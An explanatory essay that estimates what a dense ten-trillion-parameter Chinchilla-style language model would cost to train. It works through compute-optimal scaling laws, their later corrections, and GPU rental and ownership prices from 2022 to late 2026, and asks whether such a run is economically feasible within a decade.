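# The cost of training a ten-trillion-parameter Chinchilla-style model, and whether it is economically feasible within a decade

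## The question asked in 2022 and what it means

A "10T Chinchilla" is a hypothetical large language model, an AI system that learns to write by predicting text. It would have ten trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind estimated how much training text is best for a model of a given size. The makers of a 10T Chinchilla would use the amount estimated for ten trillion parameters. Chinchilla itself is a far smaller model that DeepMind built to test the estimate.

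In 2022 a member of LessWrong, an internet forum whose users have long discussed the risks of artificial intelligence, asked what it would cost to train a ten-trillion-parameter Chinchilla-style model. The asker had heard several people say that such a model would be "pretty terrifying". Two people who replied estimated the cost at tens of billions of dollars, with one range reaching past $100 billion. The computer scientist Boaz Barak gave a rule of thumb that produces a similar figure, about $50 billion, in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate*, a June 2022 post on the blog Windows on Theory. The asker later summed up the replies as an estimate that these models "will not be economically feasible for at least 10 years", which means until about 2032.

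Neither of the two replies that gave a price also gave a date. To estimate a ten-year wait from a price, one has to assume how fast the price will fall and how much a buyer will pay, and the asker's one-line summary states neither assumption.

That summary comes from a comment under Jacob Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (2022), a post in which Steinhardt, a statistician, predicted how well AI systems would soon do on a test of hard high-school mathematics problems and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from dozens of subjects. Google had just built Minerva, a model for mathematics, and the version with 540 billion parameters did only 7% better on the mathematics test than the version with 62 billion. Steinhardt remarked that continuing to improve by size alone looked "relatively expensive". The asker called this a "silver lining" and cited the replies about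 the 10T Chinchilla in support. Steinhardt's later post *AI Forecasting Two Years In* dates the forecasts to 17 July 2022, so the exchange took place after that.

The asker was relieved but also worried about hardware. Some start-ups were designing chips only for AI calculations. The asker wrote that such companies tend to exaggerate and that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had beaten several of them, but still wanted to know how likely it was that one would release something that made a Chinchilla-style model of 10 to 100 trillion parameters feasible in less than five years. That would bring the date forward to about 2027.

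Another comment in the thread disputed the verdict but not the price. The commenter called a price like $20 billion "not that absurd", since technology and algorithms get cheaper with experience and budgets could be much larger. The commenter jokingly compared it with the even larger sum Elon Musk seemed about to lose on a single impulse purchase, and with the $500 billion that the Saudi crown prince was putting into a new city in the desert. Someone who accepts all the 2022 cost estimates can still expect the model before 2032, because computation gets cheaper, training methods improve, or a richer buyer turns up.

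The asker's relief also depended on the premise that the abilities people feared would arrive only with this particular model. One reply to the original question disputed that, predicting that a model with the abilities people expected of a 10T Chinchilla would cost at most a small multiple of what GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had cost. Progress on MMLU gives that reply some support. Chinchilla held the record in mid-2022 with 67.5%, and Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by June 2023. An exam score is a poor measure of how frightening a model is, but the increase does show that abilities can improve a lot without anyone building a 10T Chinchilla.

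### What training consumes

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Before training, the model's parameters hold random values, so these probabilities are useless. The training program feeds in real text and adjusts each parameter slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. It repeats this until it has gone through all the training text.

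Researchers measure progress by the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token, where lower is better. The error on one token is usually defined as the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token. If that probability is one half, the error is 0.69; if it is one in a hundred, the error is 4.6. No model can bring the loss down to zero, because a writer's next word is not always predictable.

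Training computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer. (FLOP/s, operations per second, measures speed, and forum discussions of training costs often confuse the two.) Lennart Heim, a researcher who studies the computation behind AI systems, puts the training of GPT-3 at 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Each parameter takes part in a small, fixed number of operations for every token, so the total is proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. A 10T Chinchilla has about 143 times the parameters of Chinchilla and needs roughly 143 times the text, so it takes more than 20,000 times the computation, which is why the 2022 prices were so high.

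### Why the question was about a Chinchilla

Before 2022, a lab that wanted a better model mostly added parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues list the largest models of the time with their training text, and dividing tokens by parameters shows how thinly the text was spread:

| Model | Maker | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | Google | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
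| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

The labs' reason for this was a scaling law that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020. The law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its parameters, data and computation. Based on it, Kaplan's team recommended that a lab with ten times the computation make its model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text.

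Hoffmann and colleagues trace part of the error in that advice to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Engineers normally lower it over the course of a run so that the model settles. The 2020 experiments used the same schedule for every run, whatever its length. Partway through a long schedule, the learning rate is still high, so the loss is worse than it would be in a run planned to stop at that point. Short runs therefore looked worse than they were. With a small budget, this made a very small model trained for longer seem the better choice. The effect faded with larger budgets, so the best model size appeared to grow faster with budget than it really does. Most of the 2020 runs also used very small models, many with under 100 million parameters.

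DeepMind's researchers trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and matched the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run. They were looking for the compute-optimal combination of parameters and tokens, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training computation. They found that the two should grow in equal proportion, so a model with twice as many parameters should be trained on twice as many tokens.

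DeepMind tested this at full scale by training Chinchilla with about the same amount of computation as Gopher, its 280-billion-parameter model. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters, 70 billion, and was trained on more than four times the text, 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, GPT-3 and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing across a large range of tests. On MMLU, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, Gopher 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%, according to the results table in Steinhardt's post. The comparison with Gopher is fair because, by Heim's figures, Chinchilla used slightly less computation (5.8 × 10²³ FLOP against 6.3 × 10²³). Chinchilla is also cheaper to run once trained because it is smaller.

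*Is the scaling race finally on*, posted on LessWrong a week after the paper, observed that labs had copied GPT-3 "again and again" without publishing anything far beyond its parameter count, and suggested that the new result explained why. In September 2022, in the comments under Cleo Nardo's *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?*, the forum member Jacob Cannell wrote that the paper should mainly weaken confidence in scaling laws in general. His view has some basis, since the advice of 2020 had lasted two years, and the 10T Chinchilla is more than 600 times larger than the largest model DeepMind used to fit the scaling law that replaced it.

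The change from the 2020 advice to DeepMind's rule greatly raises the cost of a ten-trillion-parameter model. Such a model has 57 times as many parameters as GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The 2020 advice was to increase parameters 5.5-fold and text 1.8-fold for each tenfold increase in computation. Reaching ten trillion parameters would therefore take about 2.4 tenfold increases in computation (5.5 to the power 2.37 is 57) and only four times as much text (1.8 to the power 2.37 is 4), or about 1.2 trillion tokens. By DeepMind's main estimate, the same model should have about 216 trillion tokens, which is 180 times as much text and therefore requires 180 times as much computation. One of the people who replied in 2022 made a similar comparison in dollars, and priced a ten-trillion-parameter model with GPT-3's amount of text at no more than about $360 million. A price in the tens of billions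 therefore comes more from the Chinchilla rule than from the number of parameters.

The price also depends on whether the model is dense or sparse. A dense model uses all its parameters on every token, while a sparse model, or mixture of experts, uses only some of them and so needs much less computation for the same total number of parameters. The asker had a "GPT-3-like" model in mind, and GPT-3 and Chinchilla are both dense, so a 10T Chinchilla here always means a dense model. The distinction already mattered in practice in 2022, because Google had built a sparse model, the Switch Transformer, with well over a trillion parameters in total, while the largest dense models had about half a trillion.

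### Three meanings of "feasible"

Suppose a family is considering a swimming pool. The pool is possible if the garden is big enough and a builder can dig there. It is affordable if the family has the money or can borrow it. It is worthwhile if they would rather have it than a new roof or a season ticket to the public pool. The family could easily judge two of these correctly and the third incorrectly.

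A training run is possible if the chips, electricity and text exist and engineers can make them work together. It is affordable if some organisation can pay for it, and worthwhile if it is a better use of the money than the alternatives, most obviously a smaller model trained by better methods. Whether it is worthwhile also depends on the cost of using the model after training. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out in *Scaling AI* that models with many more than a billion parameters often do not fit on a single graphics processor, which makes them more cumbersome and expensive to use. Each copy of a ten-trillion-parameter model would need many processors for as long as anyone used it.

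People conflated these meanings in the 2022 verdict and in the discussion behind it. One of the two people who priced the training run added that there was not enough text for it, which, if true, makes the model impossible at any price. The other calculated that Google would need 912 years to train it on the equipment it had used for PaLM, its largest language model at the time. This is also a doubt about whether the model is possible, but more chips would remove it. The price estimates and the joke about Musk are about what somebody can afford.

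Steinhardt's remark about Minerva belongs under the third meaning. Google could clearly have trained a larger model, but Steinhardt questioned whether that was a sensible way to improve the score. In the same post, he ranked the easy improvements that were still available. A better way of choosing among many attempted answers ranked first, worth up to 25 points on the mathematics test, while a larger model ranked near the bottom, at "probably a couple percent".

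The word "economically" in the asker's summary rules out the first meaning but not the other two, which can have different answers. For example, a company might have the money to train a 10T Chinchilla in 2029 but choose to spend it on something else. The ten-year verdict would then be right that the model isn't worth training, even though a company could afford it.

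## How much computation the model needs

The price of a training run starts with a count of arithmetic operations. For a dense model, the usual estimate is

C = 6ND

where C is the training computation in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020), the source of the older scaling law, derives the factor of 6 by counting the operations each parameter requires per token. To predict the next token, the model multiplies each parameter by a number computed from the text and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two operations. To learn from the prediction, the training program works back through the model and does two more multiply-and-add steps per parameter, one to find how the parameter affected the error and one to pass the error back to the previous layer. These two steps take four operations,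 which brings the total to six.

The formula leaves out some smaller computations, such as comparing the tokens in a passage with one another. Hoffmann and colleagues did a fuller count for six model sizes and got totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND, so the omissions make little difference. For GPT-3, the formula gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, close to Heim's figure of 3.1 × 10²³.

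Training Chinchilla took about 6 × 70 billion parameters × 1.4 trillion tokens, or 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. A ten-trillion-parameter version would have 143 times as many parameters and train on 143 times as many tokens, so it would need about 20,400 times as much computation, or 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. This estimate assumes that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is the same at every size. DeepMind estimated that ratio in three ways, and at ten trillion parameters the results differ by a factor of more than six.

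### DeepMind's three estimates

In the training-curve method, the researchers trained models of fixed sizes, from 70 million to over 10 billion parameters, using four schedules for each size, the longest 16 times as long as the shortest. At each of 1,500 levels of computation, they found the run with the lowest loss. A line fitted through these runs gives the best model size and amount of text for larger budgets.

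In the fixed-budget method, the researchers chose nine amounts of computation between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and tried different model sizes within each. A model that is too small has too few parameters to make full use of its training text, while one that is too large uses up the computation before it has trained on enough text. Loss therefore falls and then rises as model size increases. The researchers fitted a parabola to each of these curves, took its lowest point as the best size, and again drew a line through the results.

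The loss-formula method fits one equation to the final losses of all the runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss and E is the part of it that no model can remove. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is from having limited text. For a given amount of computation, the loss is lowest when αA/N^α = βB/D^β, the point where 1% more parameters would reduce the loss as much as 1% more text.

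All three methods produce power laws in which the best number of parameters grows as C^a and the best number of tokens grows as C^b, where C is the training compute.

| Method | a | b | Tokens for 1 billion parameters | Tokens for 10 trillion parameters | FLOP for 10 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 20.2 billion | 216 trillion | 1.30 × 10²⁸ |
| Fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 | 20.0 billion | 292 trillion | 1.75 × 10²⁸ |
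| Loss formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 27.1 billion | 1,425 trillion | 8.55 × 10²⁸ |

Small differences between the methods' exponents compound over a long extrapolation. The amount of training text grows as N to the power b/a, which is 1.00, 1.04 and 1.17 for the three methods. In the table, increasing N 10,000-fold, from one billion parameters to ten trillion, multiplies the text by about 10,700 with the training-curve method, 14,600 with fixed budgets and 52,600 with the loss formula. The estimates are close together at one billion parameters because that is roughly the middle of the range of model sizes DeepMind trained.

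Ten trillion parameters is far outside that range. The model would need 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, more than four million times the largest budget in the fixed-budget experiments, which was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Chinchilla itself supports the rule at about 200 times that experimental budget, but the remaining factor of 22,000 is untested. When DeepMind resampled the fixed-budget data, the values of b fell mostly between 0.483 and 0.529. Starting from 20 billion tokens at one billion parameters, those two values give about 110 trillion and 620 trillion tokens for the 10T Chinchilla, so the difference between 216 and 292 trillion is well within the statistical uncertainty.

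Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed that the best model size grew more slowly at the upper end of their compute budgets, and warned that they might still be overestimating the best size for large models. If this slowdown continues, ten trillion parameters would be the right size only for a budget above 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and the model would need correspondingly more training text.

### The correction of 2024

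The loss formula disagreed with the other estimates even at Chinchilla's own scale. It implied about 70 tokens per parameter, but DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI tried to replicate the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). DeepMind had not published the underlying data, so they recovered 245 runs from a graph in DeepMind's paper, using the position of each dot to get the model's size and computation, and its colour to get the loss. They excluded five outliers from their main fit.

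Besiroglu and colleagues found that DeepMind's constants did not fit DeepMind's own data well. The fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which one of the DeepMind paper's lead authors confirmed. The same fault explains why DeepMind reported such a narrow range for b, from 0.542 to 0.543. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that a range this narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind probably had fewer than 500.

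Rounding added to the error in the Chinchilla paper's constants. The paper gives β, the exponent on the text term, as 0.28, but a comment in its source file has 0.2849. For models of ordinary size, the difference biases the text term by about 13%. The effect is much larger at ten trillion parameters, where the condition for the lowest loss gives about 3,200 trillion tokens with the rounded constants and 1,700 trillion with the unrounded ones.

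The corrected formula is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Setting N to ten trillion and solving αA/N^α = βB/D^β for D gives about 144 trillion tokens, or 14 per parameter. Training then takes about 8.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP (6 × 10¹³ × 1.44 × 10¹⁴). This method previously gave by far the highest estimate, but its estimate is now a third below the training-curve figure. The 1,425 trillion tokens in DeepMind's table came largely from a fitting error, so the figure's appearance there is not a good reason to use it as an upper estimate.

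The corrected estimate is still imprecise. Besiroglu and colleagues found that their fit was compatible with 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more. For ten trillion parameters, that means 40 to 400 trillion tokens and 2.4 × 10²⁷ to 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), researchers at Stanford and EPFL found three possible readings of the parameter counts used in DeepMind's fits, which differed by up to 15.2%. The choice made no meaningful difference to the optimal number of tokens per parameter. Larger systematic errors could have changed the trend in this ratio, but the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter held under most of the errors they tested.

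### What the computation would buy

The loss formula also predicts how good the model would be. The table below compares Chinchilla with a ten-trillion-parameter model trained on 216 trillion tokens, using both DeepMind's published constants and the corrected ones.

| Model and constants | Unavoidable loss | Loss from limited parameters | Loss from limited text | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
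| Chinchilla, original | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 10T Chinchilla, original | 1.690 | 0.015 | 0.040 | 1.75 |
| Chinchilla, corrected | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| 10T Chinchilla, corrected | 1.817 | 0.015 | 0.012 | 1.84 |

With the corrected constants, 22,000 times the computation lowers the loss by 0.13. The probability the model typically gives the correct next token (the geometric mean) rises from about 14% to 16%, or to 17% with the original constants. Small differences in loss can accompany substantial differences in benchmark scores. The corrected formula puts Gopher's loss at 2.00, only 0.026 above Chinchilla's, yet Chinchilla scored more than seven points higher on MMLU. The predicted drop in loss from Chinchilla to the 10T model is five times as large as that gap, but the formula can't be used to predict which abilities the larger model would gain.

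The prediction is also uncertain. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data, and looked for other constants that fitted each set at least as well as those from the standard procedure. Extrapolated to 300 times the largest computation in the data, the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set, in the computation needed to reach the same loss. Part of this gap arose because the standard procedure had missed the best fit, but in an artificial example, two fits within 1% of the best possible one differed by a factor of 75.

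Near the compute-optimal point, the formula's predicted loss depends little on the amount of text. With the corrected constants, halving the text from 144 to 72 trillion tokens would halve the computation and raise the predicted loss by only about 0.004. A lab that wanted ten trillion parameters for reasons other than compute efficiency could therefore train on much less text than the compute-optimal amount.

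### Later scaling laws for dense models

Meta's engineers saw the same flattening when they planned Llama 3, a family of dense models with up to 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that they repeated DeepMind's fixed-budget method on their own data, with budgets of up to 10²² FLOP. For the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP they planned to spend, the method gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter. This is twice Chinchilla's ratio, so it raises the estimate.

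The size of the increase depends on the third decimal place of an exponent. Meta gives the optimal number of tokens as 0.29 × C^0.53. Combined with C = 6ND, this implies about 250 trillion tokens and 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP for ten trillion parameters. But 0.53 must be rounded, because at Llama 3's own budget it yields only 10.5 trillion tokens, not the 16.55 trillion Meta reports. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recovered Meta's data points from a graph and got 0.537, which yields close to 16.55 trillion. With that exponent, the ten-trillion-parameter model needs about 660 trillion tokens and 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

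Czech and colleagues argued that the fixed-budget method is biased. The valleys are not true parabolas, so the lowest point of a fitted parabola is slightly off, even with perfect data, unless α and β are equal. Meta's bigger problem was that the model sizes at some budgets were bunched to one side of the valley. Compared with a direct fit of the loss formula, Meta's method overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60%. If the same 60% applied at larger budgets, the 660 trillion tokens would fall to about 240 trillion and the computation to 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is close to DeepMind's main estimate.

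Other researchers have questioned the formula rather than the fitting. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained about 1,000 models at the Chinese company StepFun and, in *Predictable Scale*, proposed a law called Farseer, in which the benefit of extra text depends on the size of the model. They fitted it to small models and tested it on larger runs, including one with 25 billion parameters. Its average error was 0.50%, against 2.68% for a Chinchilla-type formula. By their analysis, 20 tokens per parameter is right only for budgets of around 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP, and the best ratio rises steadily for larger budgets. This too raises the estimate, but Farseer can't be used to calculate a figure for ten trillion parameters, because the exponent on text in the published formula shrinks from 0.31 at one billion parameters to 0.01 at ten trillion, where extra text would do almost nothing.

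A team at Meta has since disputed Li and colleagues' conclusion that the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises as budgets grow. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) point out that DeepMind's formula treats the two kinds of extra loss as independent, whereas measured losses show that enlarging the model and the text together helps more than the separate effects would suggest. Their formula raises the sum of the two terms to a power, which reduces prediction errors by a factor of 1.5 to 3 and leaves the condition for the best mix unchanged. When they fitted it to 302 of the Farseer runs, the best ratio fell as budgets grew. Slopes measured directly from the data, without any formula, also showed it falling. When they fitted the formula to a smaller set of Meta's own runs, however, the ratio rose.

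Solving Videau and colleagues' two fits for ten trillion parameters gives about 180 trillion tokens and 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP from the Farseer runs, and about 1,460 trillion tokens and 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP from Meta's. These figures are rough because the published constants are rounded. Both fits use the same formula, so the eightfold gap comes from the models and their training text.

Program code is an extreme example. In 2022 DeepMind tried the fixed-budget method on code and found that text should grow slightly more slowly than parameters. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) reports a Chinchilla-type fit to 117 runs on code in which text grows much faster than parameters, as N to the power 1.63. Extended to ten trillion parameters, that fit gives about 400,000 trillion tokens. This is not a reliable forecast, but a lab that trained its 10T model mostly on code could not assume that DeepMind's ratio applies.

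### The range for a 10T Chinchilla

Excluding the code result and DeepMind's faulty fit, the estimates for a dense model range from about 9 × 10²⁷ to 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The corrected loss formula, the Farseer runs as refitted by Videau and colleagues, DeepMind's two other methods and the adjusted Llama 3 law all fall between 9 × 10²⁷ and 1.8 × 10²⁸. Only the unadjusted Llama 3 law and Meta's newer runs are well above that.

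The calculations that follow therefore use 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP as their central figure, for ten trillion parameters and 216 trillion tokens (whether that much text exists is a separate question). This is DeepMind's main estimate, and later work has given no good reason to change it. It is about 340 times the computation Meta planned for the largest Llama 3. Because the cost of the final run is proportional to the computation, the true cost could range from about a third less than a price based on this figure to about seven times that price.

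## From computation to dollars

AI companies train large models on specialised processors, mostly graphics processors (GPUs) made by Nvidia, which anyone can rent by the hour. The cost of a training run is the number of chip-hours it takes multiplied by the price of one:

dollars = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak FLOP/s is the chip's maximum speed according to its manufacturer. Utilisation is the share of that speed a training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. There are 3,600 seconds in an hour, so the part in brackets is the number of useful operations one chip performs in an hour.

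Nvidia's A100 chip, released in 2020, has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. At 50% utilisation it performs 5.6 × 10¹⁷ useful operations an hour. Chinchilla's 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP would take about a million chip-hours and cost $1.6 million at $1.50 per chip-hour. The 10T Chinchilla's 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP would take 23 billion chip-hours and cost about $35 billion.

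To save memory, training programs often discard intermediate results and compute them again later. The 6ND formula excludes this repeated work, so it needs a utilisation figure that also excludes it. For Google's PaLM, utilisation was 46.2% without the repeated operations and 57.8% with them. Using the higher figure with 6ND would underestimate the cost of the run by a fifth.

### Three early estimates

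The two LessWrong members who priced the model in 2022 both scaled up the cost of an existing model. One guessed that Chinchilla had cost $1–5 million and multiplied by 20,449, the increase in computation, to get "20.5 billion to 122.5 billion usd". The upper figure should be $102 billion, which is $5 million multiplied by 20,449. The same member also priced a version trained on as much text as GPT-3 at up to $358 million, about twice what the inputs give.

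The guess about Chinchilla was reasonable. *The AI Brick Wall* (Patel, 2023), an article for the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that MosaicML was offering to train a model of Chinchilla's size and quality for about $2.5 million. Scaling up that price in the same way gives $51 billion for the ten-trillion-parameter model.

The other LessWrong member started from PaLM, having earlier estimated that its final training run cost $9–17 million. PaLM took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the 10T Chinchilla would take 5,200 times as much, so its estimated cost was $47–88 billion. Multiplying PaLM's 64 days of training, on about 6,000 chips, by the same 5,200 gives the 912 years. Google would have needed about 23 million of those chips to finish in 90 days.

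Patel calculated the cost directly from chip-hours, using a rent of about $1.50 an hour for an A100 in a large cluster, a figure from a survey of start-ups and larger companies. Patel also assumed that utilisation rises from 40% to 60% as models get larger. The result for ten trillion parameters was about $30 billion, close to the $29 billion that the formula gives at 60% utilisation.

All three estimates use nearly the same amount of computation, between 1.2 and 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, so they differ almost entirely because of the price of computation. The table gives this price per 10¹⁸ FLOP, or a billion billion operations.

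| Estimate | Starting point | Price of 10¹⁸ FLOP | 10T Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong, from Chinchilla | A guess of $1–5 million | $1.70–8.50 | $20–102 billion |
| LessWrong, from PaLM | Cloud rents for Google's chips | $3.60–6.80 | $47–88 billion |
| Patel | A100 at $1.50 an hour, 60% utilisation | $2.20 | $30 billion |

The range in the first row is wide because the guess behind it was wide. The PaLM estimate is higher than Patel's mainly because its rent came from public cloud prices for TPU v3, a Google chip one generation older than the TPU v4 on which Google trained PaLM. With A100s at $1.50 an hour and PaLM's utilisation of 46.2%, the estimates would have been about $7 million for PaLM and $38 billion for the 10T Chinchilla. Patel also assumes somewhat optimistic utilisation. At 40%, training the 10T Chinchilla on the same chips at the same rent would cost $43 billion.

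Patel called the run "not practical" because it would have taken more than two years on a million A100s, rather than because of the $30 billion. Finishing in about three months would have required hundreds of billions of dollars for the servers alone. Patel also doubted that a model of that size would work at the error rates of the time.

### The same run at late-2026 rents

Nvidia's B200, a widely rented AI chip in 2026, has a peak speed of about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. That is seven times the speed of the A100 and a little over twice that of the H100, the generation between them. *Cheapest B200 cloud GPU prices*, from the rental tracker GPU Cloud Prices, describes the B200 as having two to three times the H100's throughput. Newer chips can train faster at lower precision, but 16-bit arithmetic allows a direct comparison with the early estimates.

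A utilisation of 40% is a sensible middle assumption for the B200. Meta's engineers reported 38–43% for the largest Llama 3 model, which they trained on up to 16,000 H100s, and a 10T Chinchilla would need far more chips working together. At 40% utilisation, a B200 performs 3.24 × 10¹⁸ useful operations an hour, so the run would take 4.0 billion chip-hours.

The rent is less certain. Сизов (2026), in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, a Ukrainian article of 5 December, gives two index prices for an hour on a B200: $8.92 from the price-tracking firm Ornn and $6.62 from SemiAnalysis. Three months earlier they had been $6.38 and $5.52. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, found a median listed price of $7.99 in November 2026 among providers that rent the chip without a long commitment. The B300, a newer chip with about the same 16-bit speed, had a median of $9.32 on those terms but only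 $5.02 for customers who reserved it in advance. (Different providers supplied the two B300 prices, so the gap is not simply a discount.)

Rents at the top of the market were even higher, but falling. In a 30 November newsletter post, *AI*, Parekh (2026) puts SpaceX's rent for B200-generation chips at about $11 an hour, down from $15.50.

These prices give the following estimates for the final run:

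| Case | Rent per chip-hour | Utilisation | Chip-hours | Final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $5.02 (B300, reserved) | 50% | 3.2 billion | $16 billion |
| Middle | $6.62 (B200, SemiAnalysis index) | 40% | 4.0 billion | $27 billion |
| High | $11 (SpaceX) | 35% | 4.6 billion | $50 billion |

The middle case uses the lowest of the three market-wide prices for the B200, because a customer who wanted billions of chip-hours would negotiate a discount. Training on older H100s would cost a similar amount, $30 billion, at Sarı's median reserved price of $3.26 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation.

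The middle estimate is only slightly below Patel's $30 billion of nearly four years earlier, partly because Patel assumed higher utilisation. With 40% utilisation in both calculations, the cost has fallen from $43 billion to $27 billion. The other reason is that rents rose in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists the B200 at $3.68 an hour in April 2026, a price at which the run would have cost $15 billion. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that a one-year contract for the older H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, as demand for AI services grew faster than the supply of chips.

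Reports from the end of the year conflict on where rents were heading. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of chips. According to Сизов, however, Ornn saw only one small dip after new limits on remote access to the chips, and other index providers saw no effect on demand. Over 2026, chip rents rose while the prices AI companies charge their users fell, according to *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026). SpaceX's price cut is compatible with rising average rents, since $11 was still well above both indexes.

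B200s would have to rent for about $2.50 an hour to bring the run down to $10 billion at 40% utilisation. One provider offered them for $2.14 at the start of June 2026, but only as spot capacity, which the provider can take back at any time. Spot capacity is useful for small jobs that can stop and restart, but nobody could assemble a cluster of a million chips from it.

The posted prices aren't really meant for a buyer of this size. Sarı could confirm availability for only 15% of B200 listings. SemiAnalysis describes the largest rentals as private contracts of four to five years, mostly with AI companies, for clusters drawing 50 or 100 megawatts. A 100-megawatt cluster holds about 48,000 GB300s, which are B300-generation chips installed in large racks. Finishing the 10T Chinchilla in 180 days would take about 930,000 B200s, roughly 19 times as many chips. A customer looking for that many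 at once could easily push up the price.

The computation estimates range from 9 × 10²⁷ to 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which would cost $18–184 billion at the middle rent and utilisation. Most of the estimates come to less than $37 billion.

### What the run costs a company that owns the chips

A rental price includes the owner's profit. A company that trains on its own chips can use them for other work and still has them after the run, so the run's cost should include only the value they lose during it.

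Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, worked out this kind of cost for models released up to the end of 2023. They were at Epoch AI and Stanford University. They began with the purchase price of a chip and multiplied it by about 1.64 for the rest of the server (ordinary processors, memory, connections between the chips and the seller's markup), then by 1.23 for the network that links the servers. They assumed that hardware loses value as fast as newer chips improve on it, which they put at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so that after one year it is worth 72% of its price. The cost of a run is then approximately

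value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is 0.14 multiplied by the natural logarithm of 10. Electricity is a separate item. On average, the AI chips made up 44% of the combined hardware and electricity cost, the rest of the servers 29%, the network 17% and electricity 9%.

Temple 8's *The Architecture of the Future*, an investment newsletter, gives a B200 price of $40,000 for late 2025. Cottier and colleagues' two multipliers raise this to about $81,000 per chip, including the rest of the cluster. At that cost, a new chip loses $2.97 of value an hour, so the 4.0 billion chip-hours needed to train the 10T Chinchilla cost $11.9 billion.

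Electricity would add about $0.7 billion, bringing the total to $12.6 billion. This assumes an industrial price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and a draw of 2.1 kilowatts per chip, based on SemiAnalysis' figure of 48,000 chips for 100 megawatts.

This is a little under half the $27 billion it would cost to rent the same chips. Cottier and colleagues also found that rental prices gave estimates about twice as high, on average, for earlier models. They consider the lower estimates more realistic for the largest models, because the companies that train them usually own their chips or have private rental agreements.

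The $81,000 price may be too high. The Chinese financial site CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) reports that cloud companies recover the cost of a B200 from about nine months of rent. Nine months is about 6,570 hours, or $43,000 at SemiAnalysis' rent and $59,000 at Ornn's. If those amounts cover the server and network as well as the chip, depreciation on the 10T run would be only $6–9 billion.

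The rate of depreciation is also debatable. Temple 8 points out that the memory in these chips has become more expensive, and expects a B200 bought at the end of 2025 to cost more to replace a year later. Its owner might then say the chip has lost no value. A more cautious owner might write the chips off over two years, the period used in Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023). At $81,000 per chip, a two-year write-off makes the hardware cost of the run $18 billion.

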